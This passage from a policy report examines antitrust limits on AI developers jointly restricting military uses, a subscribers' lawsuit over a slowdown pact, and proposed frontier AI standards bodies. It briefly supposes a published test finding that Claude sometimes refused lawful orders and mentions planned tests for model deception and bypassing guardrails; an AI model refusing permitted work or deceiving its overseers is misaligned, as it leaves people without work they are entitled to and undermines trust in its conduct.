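A promise to withdraw together whenever the government punished one member would be even riskier, because developers would be stopping work for a government customer until it gave in, as the trial lawyers did. They could more safely promise to support one another in court, as Microsoft supported Anthropic.

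Using an outside auditor might slightly reduce the antitrust risk. Felstead (2025) discusses a plan for pausing development in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. If one developer's model fails a test, the auditor tells the others to stop similar work. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, but warns that it could still function as a joint limit on output because one company's failure restrains its competitors. Separate contracts requiring every developer to refuse the same uses would have the same weakness.

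### The subscribers' lawsuit

AI developers have already been sued over much looser cooperation. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

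The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* say that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

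Amodei had written that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and Altman's answer as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

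The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement can help the plaintiffs because it explains why companies would want an agreement, but it can also help the defendants because the employees were asking the government to act, and companies are free to make that request.

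The plaintiffs' weakest point is proving that there was an agreement. Four executives can approve of slowing down without agreeing on who will delay which model or for how long. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests private discussions, though these may have been about safety tests. The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement slowed improvements to their products.

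A shared code on use restrictions would give a plaintiff much better evidence, since the agreement would be in writing. A subscriber who had lost anything would be harder to find, because ordinary customers do not buy Claude for military surveillance, so the customer with a claim would be the Pentagon.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Some critics of the companies took a similar view. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

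*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced in July to let AI labs share information about threats. It has a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange details of cyberattacks. Neither measure would cover an agreement to refuse a customer.

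The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a statute on joint research, comes closer but has the same gap. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that the Act guarantees that qualifying projects are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but that it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress allow such restrictions when they respond to specific dangers, for a limited time and subject to review.

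Most antitrust specialists seem to doubt that developers need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which does not name those it quotes. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One expert warned of the "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another cited the engineers' case and argued that agencies should not trade competition for safety at all. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, was less worried, writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

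The experts were answering a question about slowing the release of new capabilities. Their confidence in the rule of reason is well founded for shared tests and research, but less so for a joint refusal to sell, which courts have treated harshly for a century.

### Permission from the government the code would resist

Almost every form of protection from antitrust liability comes from the federal government. An industry code that restricts what the Pentagon can do would therefore have to get that protection from the government the Pentagon is part of.

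The Defense Production Act offers the broadest existing protection. Under section 708, the government can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among competitors, and a company that acts within it has a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Unlike most of the Act, section 708 does not expire.

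The Defense Production Act's antitrust defence for voluntary agreements is nearly useless for a joint refusal because of its conditions. An agreement must help to provide for the national defence, and the government must first find a possible threat to that defence. The attorney general must also certify that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. The president has authorised several department heads, including the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to sponsor agreements. Hegseth is very unlikely to sponsor one that withholds AI from his own department. He might sponsor one on securing models against theft, but he could then ask for "any lawful use" terms in return.

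The Justice Department can also review a plan and state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Such letters are useful for a testing standard, but they do not bind the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. Agencies can withdraw general guidance too, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in December 2024 with their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead reports that they have since opened an inquiry into replacing those guidelines.

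A friendly administration could therefore give developers only partial protection, while a hostile one could do them a lot of damage. The Justice Department can bring criminal as well as civil cases under the Sherman Act, and the United States can sue for triple damages when an illegal agreement injures it as a buyer. If the Pentagon had to use a worse model because the best developers had all refused, government lawyers could claim the cost as damages. An illegal joint refusal would also give officials a legitimate reason to act against all the companies involved, which would make it harder to prove the kind of retaliation Judge Lin found.

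Congress is more independent of the Pentagon, but it too has tended to grant exemptions to industries that were doing what it wanted. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to develop joint guidelines on violence without facing antitrust suits. The networks issued common standards in December 1992, after years of pressure from Senator Paul Simon. But the law did not protect any discussion or agreement that led to a boycott, so even when lawmakers wanted an industry to restrict itself, they did not let its members jointly refuse to deal with anyone.

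A Congress willing to exempt an AI boycott of the Pentagon from antitrust law could more easily pass the use restrictions itself. Felstead notes, about pauses, that companies obeying a legal requirement are not conspiring. Without such a law, the developers' safest course is to lobby together, agree on tests and definitions, and decide separately what to sell. But any one of them can then still accept the Pentagon's terms.

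## The planned standards body for frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to agree on how to test models. This is the kind of joint work that is safest under antitrust law. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December, they had not launched it, published a charter or named a chief executive.

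### What the authority would do

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of that report, gives the most detailed account. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and turn labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a lab. The working group has not settled whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. Some members of the group think the center lacks the resources to keep up, but they have not agreed how the two bodies would divide the work.

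The group has discussed former officials from both parties for its top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies have approached Krishnan about the chief executive's job. A chief executive who had just left the White House would know which officials to contact when they held up a model, but those officials would also have a familiar contact if they wanted a rule changed.

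Membership is undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Its planners do not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round, although any of them could come under the standards later. xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms before any other lab, is not one of the founders. Nobody has announced a budget. With no government partner, the money would presumably come from the labs.

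### From export controls to self-regulation

The plan grew out of a summer when the US government began to control model releases without settled rules. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order also provided for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a review window before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

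Ten days later the Commerce Department used mandatory export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Lawfare reported that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". In early November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the testing framework.

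Because the tests for releasing a model are secret, the government can easily use release controls to coerce developers. An official who disliked a developer's use restrictions could delay its next model without mentioning them, and the developer would have no published test to cite when contesting the delay.

The labs had started proposing their own designs before the Commerce Department acted. OpenAI published a blueprint at the start of June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption, meaning federal law overriding state AI laws, in far more detail than the tests and assessors the system would depend on. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published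 an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, two days before the government forced the company to withdraw its models. He wrote that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's call for a stronger government is consistent with its suing the government it had, because a statutory agency with published criteria would have less room to punish a company for its contract terms than officials who need not give any criteria. Whether the agency would use its power fairly depends a great deal on who appoints its head.

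Google preferred an industry body under federal supervision. Its June paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), called for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. He told Axios that he wanted the body operating "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune called the idea politically astute, since the administration had ruled out licensing and the labs would pay for the tests (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum*, 2026).

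The Treasury Department, under Secretary Scott Bessent, soon backed a similar plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) treated a new regulator as imminent. The White House drafted an executive order, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new controls. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to 李.

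The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the companies were already talking before Amodei's September call for coordination. SAFA is a fallback for its founders, who had wanted a government supervisor and are going ahead alone partly because the White House told them to.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Its members fund it through fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. FINRA can do this work because Congress has given it powers that ordinary trade associations lack.

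Since 1983, federal law has required nearly every brokerage firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only general one, so a firm that finds FINRA's rules too strict cannot resign and keep its customers.

FINRA must send each proposed rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

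When a member breaks a rule, FINRA's staff bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Expulsion generally puts a brokerage out of business, so members take the rules seriously.

Some of FINRA's rules also govern how members treat their customers. A broker must know the essential facts about a customer and have reasonable grounds to believe that any investment it recommends is suitable. An AI equivalent could require developers to find out how a customer intends to use a model and to decline to provide it if it is not fit for that purpose. A standards body modeled on FINRA could therefore include use restrictions in its rules, although the AI proposals do not include any.

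### Which of these powers the AI bodies would have

| | Who must take part | Who has the final say on rules | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers | The SEC | Not applicable, but can expel a firm |
| Google's FARO | Any company that has developed a frontier model | A federal agency with a veto | Developers certify that they met the standards; later, outside audits |
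| Hassabis's body | Volunteers at first, later every frontier lab selling in the US | The body, under federal oversight | None at first; later, a model must pass to reach the US market |
| Anthropic's agency | Developers covered by the law | The government | Can block a release from the start |
| SAFA, as reported | Undecided | SAFA itself | None announced |

Google's design is the closest to FINRA. Companies would become members by developing a frontier model, which could at first be defined as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Experts could later replace that threshold with a measure of what models can do. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Auditors would check once a year whether each lab had followed its own published safety framework, and later whether it met common standards. Google does not specify penalties for labs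 that fail. It also mistakenly lists the American Medical Association as a precedent, because doctors do not have to join the association and are licensed by state boards.

Under Hassabis's proposal, labs would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States, including for foreign and open-weight models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger were great enough. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised the proposal.

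SAFA keeps the tests, incident reports and auditors from these designs, but none of the parts that depended on Congress or a federal agency. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are not yet defined. Without a statute, it could have only the powers its members gave it by contract.

### Testing and release, but not customers' uses

None of the published designs would restrict what a customer may do with a model. Hassabis's proposals are all safety standards. He wants tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for deception, and for attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and he would encourage labs to vet key staff, secure their systems and publish technical details of their models. Anthropic's framework is also a testing regime, and SAFA's reported tasks all concern testing, incidents and audits.

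Amodei's plan would let the government block dangerous deployments. An administration that had ordered its officials to demand "any lawful use" is very unlikely to use that power to stop its own military from deploying a model in an autonomous weapon.

Google's paper comes closest to taking a position on uses. It divides AI policy into the national security risks of frontier models, which FARO would handle, and everyday applications, for which it mostly relies on existing law. For everyday applications, Google's position is that using AI does not make an illegal act legal, which also implies that whatever was lawful before AI should stay lawful. On surveillance, however, Anthropic argued that AI lets the government do something new with data it could already buy. A critic argues in Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google is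 "helping define what counts as an AI problem". That criticism is fair here because a model that sorts Americans' location data need not be good at cyberattacks or weapons design, so neither of FARO's danger tests would cover it.

Military models might also not be tested. FARO would check developers' practices before they released a model publicly, and Google says that FARO should not replace the programmes that give national security agencies early access to models. A model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for government customers and never offered to the public, could fall outside FARO's checks unless the rules expressly covered it.

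The founders have practical reasons to leave use restrictions out of the body's standards. They have signed, or refused to sign, very different contracts with the Pentagon, so they can agree most easily on testing. Testing standards also carry less antitrust risk than a joint refusal to sell, and they do not provoke the officials whose cooperation the labs still want.

### What shared test results could protect

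A testing body could still help a developer defend a restriction based on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not dependable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he was describing his own product during a contract negotiation. A published test of every leading model would be harder to dismiss as a bargaining position.

Suppose SAFA tested whether models could tell military vehicles from civilian ones in drone footage. If a model made no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians could be 95 percent confident that its true error rate was below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, because smoke, camouflage or an unfamiliar vehicle could change the error rate. A developer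 could therefore use these figures to show that nobody had yet proved its model safe enough for this use. The Pentagon could disagree, but members of Congress could read the same results.

For this to work, SAFA would have to publish its findings. Google wants final audit reports to go to FARO in confidence, to protect trade secrets and security. That is sensible for a report on a lab's defences against hackers, but a secret finding that a model misidentifies vehicles would do little to help a developer in a public dispute.

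Foreign testers could provide a second opinion. In October the UK's AI Security Institute offered to help the industry develop good practice that might later become formal standards, although it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). American officials could not order the institute to withdraw a result, but the developers it works with could stop cooperating if they disliked what it published.

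Test results could also work against a developer. The two D.C. Circuit judges who ruled against Anthropic had already worried that Claude was unpredictable, and a published finding that it sometimes refused lawful orders would support that concern. But if the same test showed that GPT and Gemini refused as often, the Pentagon would struggle to explain why it had excluded only Claude.

The reliability argument is also temporary. AI models have improved quickly at most things people measure, and a restriction based on a failure rate is no longer justified once the rate falls far enough. Anthropic accepted this for weapons, since Amodei objected that Claude could not *yet* do the job.

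Surveillance is different, because a more accurate model makes mass surveillance more effective. SAFA could measure how often a model gathers more information about Americans than its user intended, which is one thing Amodei complained about. But if the user intends mass surveillance, there is no error to measure, and the developer has to argue that the use is wrong.

A rule about safeguards would protect developers more. SAFA could require members to keep their classifiers running for every customer, including governments, and to change them only for reasons given in writing. Google has a contract in which it agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, so it would have to renegotiate that contract or persuade the other founders to exempt military work. Such an exemption would leave developers without the rule where they most need it.

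Published standards might help most when the government pressures developers by controlling model releases. If the Commerce Department cleared one model but held back another with the same scores on SAFA's tests, and the second model's developer was arguing with the Pentagon, that developer would have the kind of comparison that Anthropic lacked in court. Its position would be stronger if Congress gave developers a right to release any model that passed. SAFA alone cannot give them that right, and the department would be free to ignore its tests.

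### With or without a government supervisor

A supervised body could not keep a use restriction for long if the government supervising it objected. Google suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee FARO. The president can dismiss the head of any of them at will, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. A FARO rule against supplying mass surveillance would need approval from one of Hegseth's cabinet colleagues. If an earlier administration had already approved the rule, a supervisor with the SEC's powers could delete it.

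An agency with the SEC's duties would have to make the deletion publicly, by publishing the proposed change, inviting comments and giving reasons that a court can review. Richard Wiley worked through the broadcasters' private code to avoid this kind of procedure. A supervised body may therefore be better protected against private pressure than an independent one, even though it could not stop an official who is prepared to overrule it publicly.

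Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. He points out that AI companies already have internal safety systems, which outside auditors could check. He has a good case for keeping the technical work away from the president. But even if SAFA were independent, its members would still need the president's officials to approve their releases and sign their contracts. The officials could pressure the members instead, and the members would change the rule themselves.

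The supervised version has much more force than SAFA because Congress can make membership compulsory, so that xAI and Meta have to follow the same rules as the founders, and can attach serious consequences to expulsion or a failed test. SAFA can bind only the companies that join, and a member that finds a rule too expensive can leave, though it might lose some customers. If banks, hospitals and insurers required models to be checked by a SAFA-approved auditor, a developer without a certificate would lose sales, much as an uncertified film lost access to cinemas. Customers could therefore make SAFA's safety standards effective, but they would not give it any power to protect a use restriction, because the Pentagon has no reason to insist on a certificate that keeps it from getting what it wants.

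Congress could make membership in the standards body compulsory and forbid the supervising agency from considering a developer's contract terms when it approves rules or releases. Each developer could then keep its own use restrictions without risking approval of its next model. The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers. None of the main proposals has made this protection a central feature.

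### The constitutional objection

American courts do not let private companies use government power to regulate their competitors unless the government stays in charge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised system in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided whether to accept them.

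FINRA's critics have had some success with this argument. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had been able to review the case. FINRA was using a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before that review, and the court held that this probably gave a private body too much power. The judges did not say that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional.

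An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same challenge. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months, so a developer could argue that a delayed release harmed it before any official had reviewed the decision. Having a federal agency review each refusal before it takes effect would probably satisfy the courts, but it would also give the executive branch the final decision in every important case. That would again expose a developer in conflict with the Pentagon to government pressure. SAFA avoids the legal challenge only because it would not compel anyone.

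Requiring developers to pass a test before release also raises a free speech objection, because it resembles film licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censors decided quickly, carried the burden of proof and went promptly to court. The courts have not settled how far an AI model counts as speech. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen concerns what the software does, and would be much easier to defend than a test of the political views in its output. Tight deadlines and access to a judge would be wise either way, since they would also make it harder for officials to use delay as a threat.

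### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who drafts them, who can take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will make it harder for open-weight developers to compete and give them little part in writing the standards.

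Hassabis has a reasonable reply to part of this. He would put independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board and exempt models below the frontier, so that universities and startups would not have to pay for tests designed for Google. SAFA's founders could adopt both ideas, but so far they are designing the body themselves. Leaving Meta and open-weight developers out of the first round spares them the cost of the tests, but it may also deny them a say in rules that will apply to them later.

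The objection applies differently to use restrictions, because most of the likely members are suppliers that have already yielded to government pressure. Google and OpenAI have signed contracts that allow any lawful use. If each founder had one vote, Anthropic would probably lose a vote on its own restrictions by two to one. Admitting more companies would answer Gomez's complaint but make this problem worse. Of the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, at least four (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) had accepted the Pentagon's terms. A board with an independent majority could decide differently, provided the companies could not dismiss its members or cut its budget after an unwelcome vote.

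### Looser agreements

The labs already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to support safety research, identify good practice and share information, and then announced a $10 million research fund, according to PulseAugur's *Frontier Model Forum names new director, launches $10M AI safety fund*. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum helps members exchange knowledge, but it cannot inspect or penalise them. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new bodies, which do not necessarily solve the problem. SAFA's three founders should take this seriously, since all of them have belonged to the Forum from the beginning.

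More companies signed the White House accord than founded SAFA. Trump published the document on 29 September, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

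The accord creates demand for auditors, whom SAFA plans to certify. It also includes xAI, which never joined the voluntary commitments of 2023. But the companies made their promises to the government, and according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make them binding. If it did, the administration could decide what the promises meant, and SAFA's standards would matter only as far as officials adopted them.

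The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is wider and vaguer than SAFA. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, one of SAFA's three founders, although the agreement required much less than SAFA would.

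Foreign governments could in principle give a code some support that Washington could not withdraw. The Paris Call does not yet provide such support. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to supply the Pentagon for any lawful use months before they signed the Call, and their promises in Paris did not require them to change those contracts.
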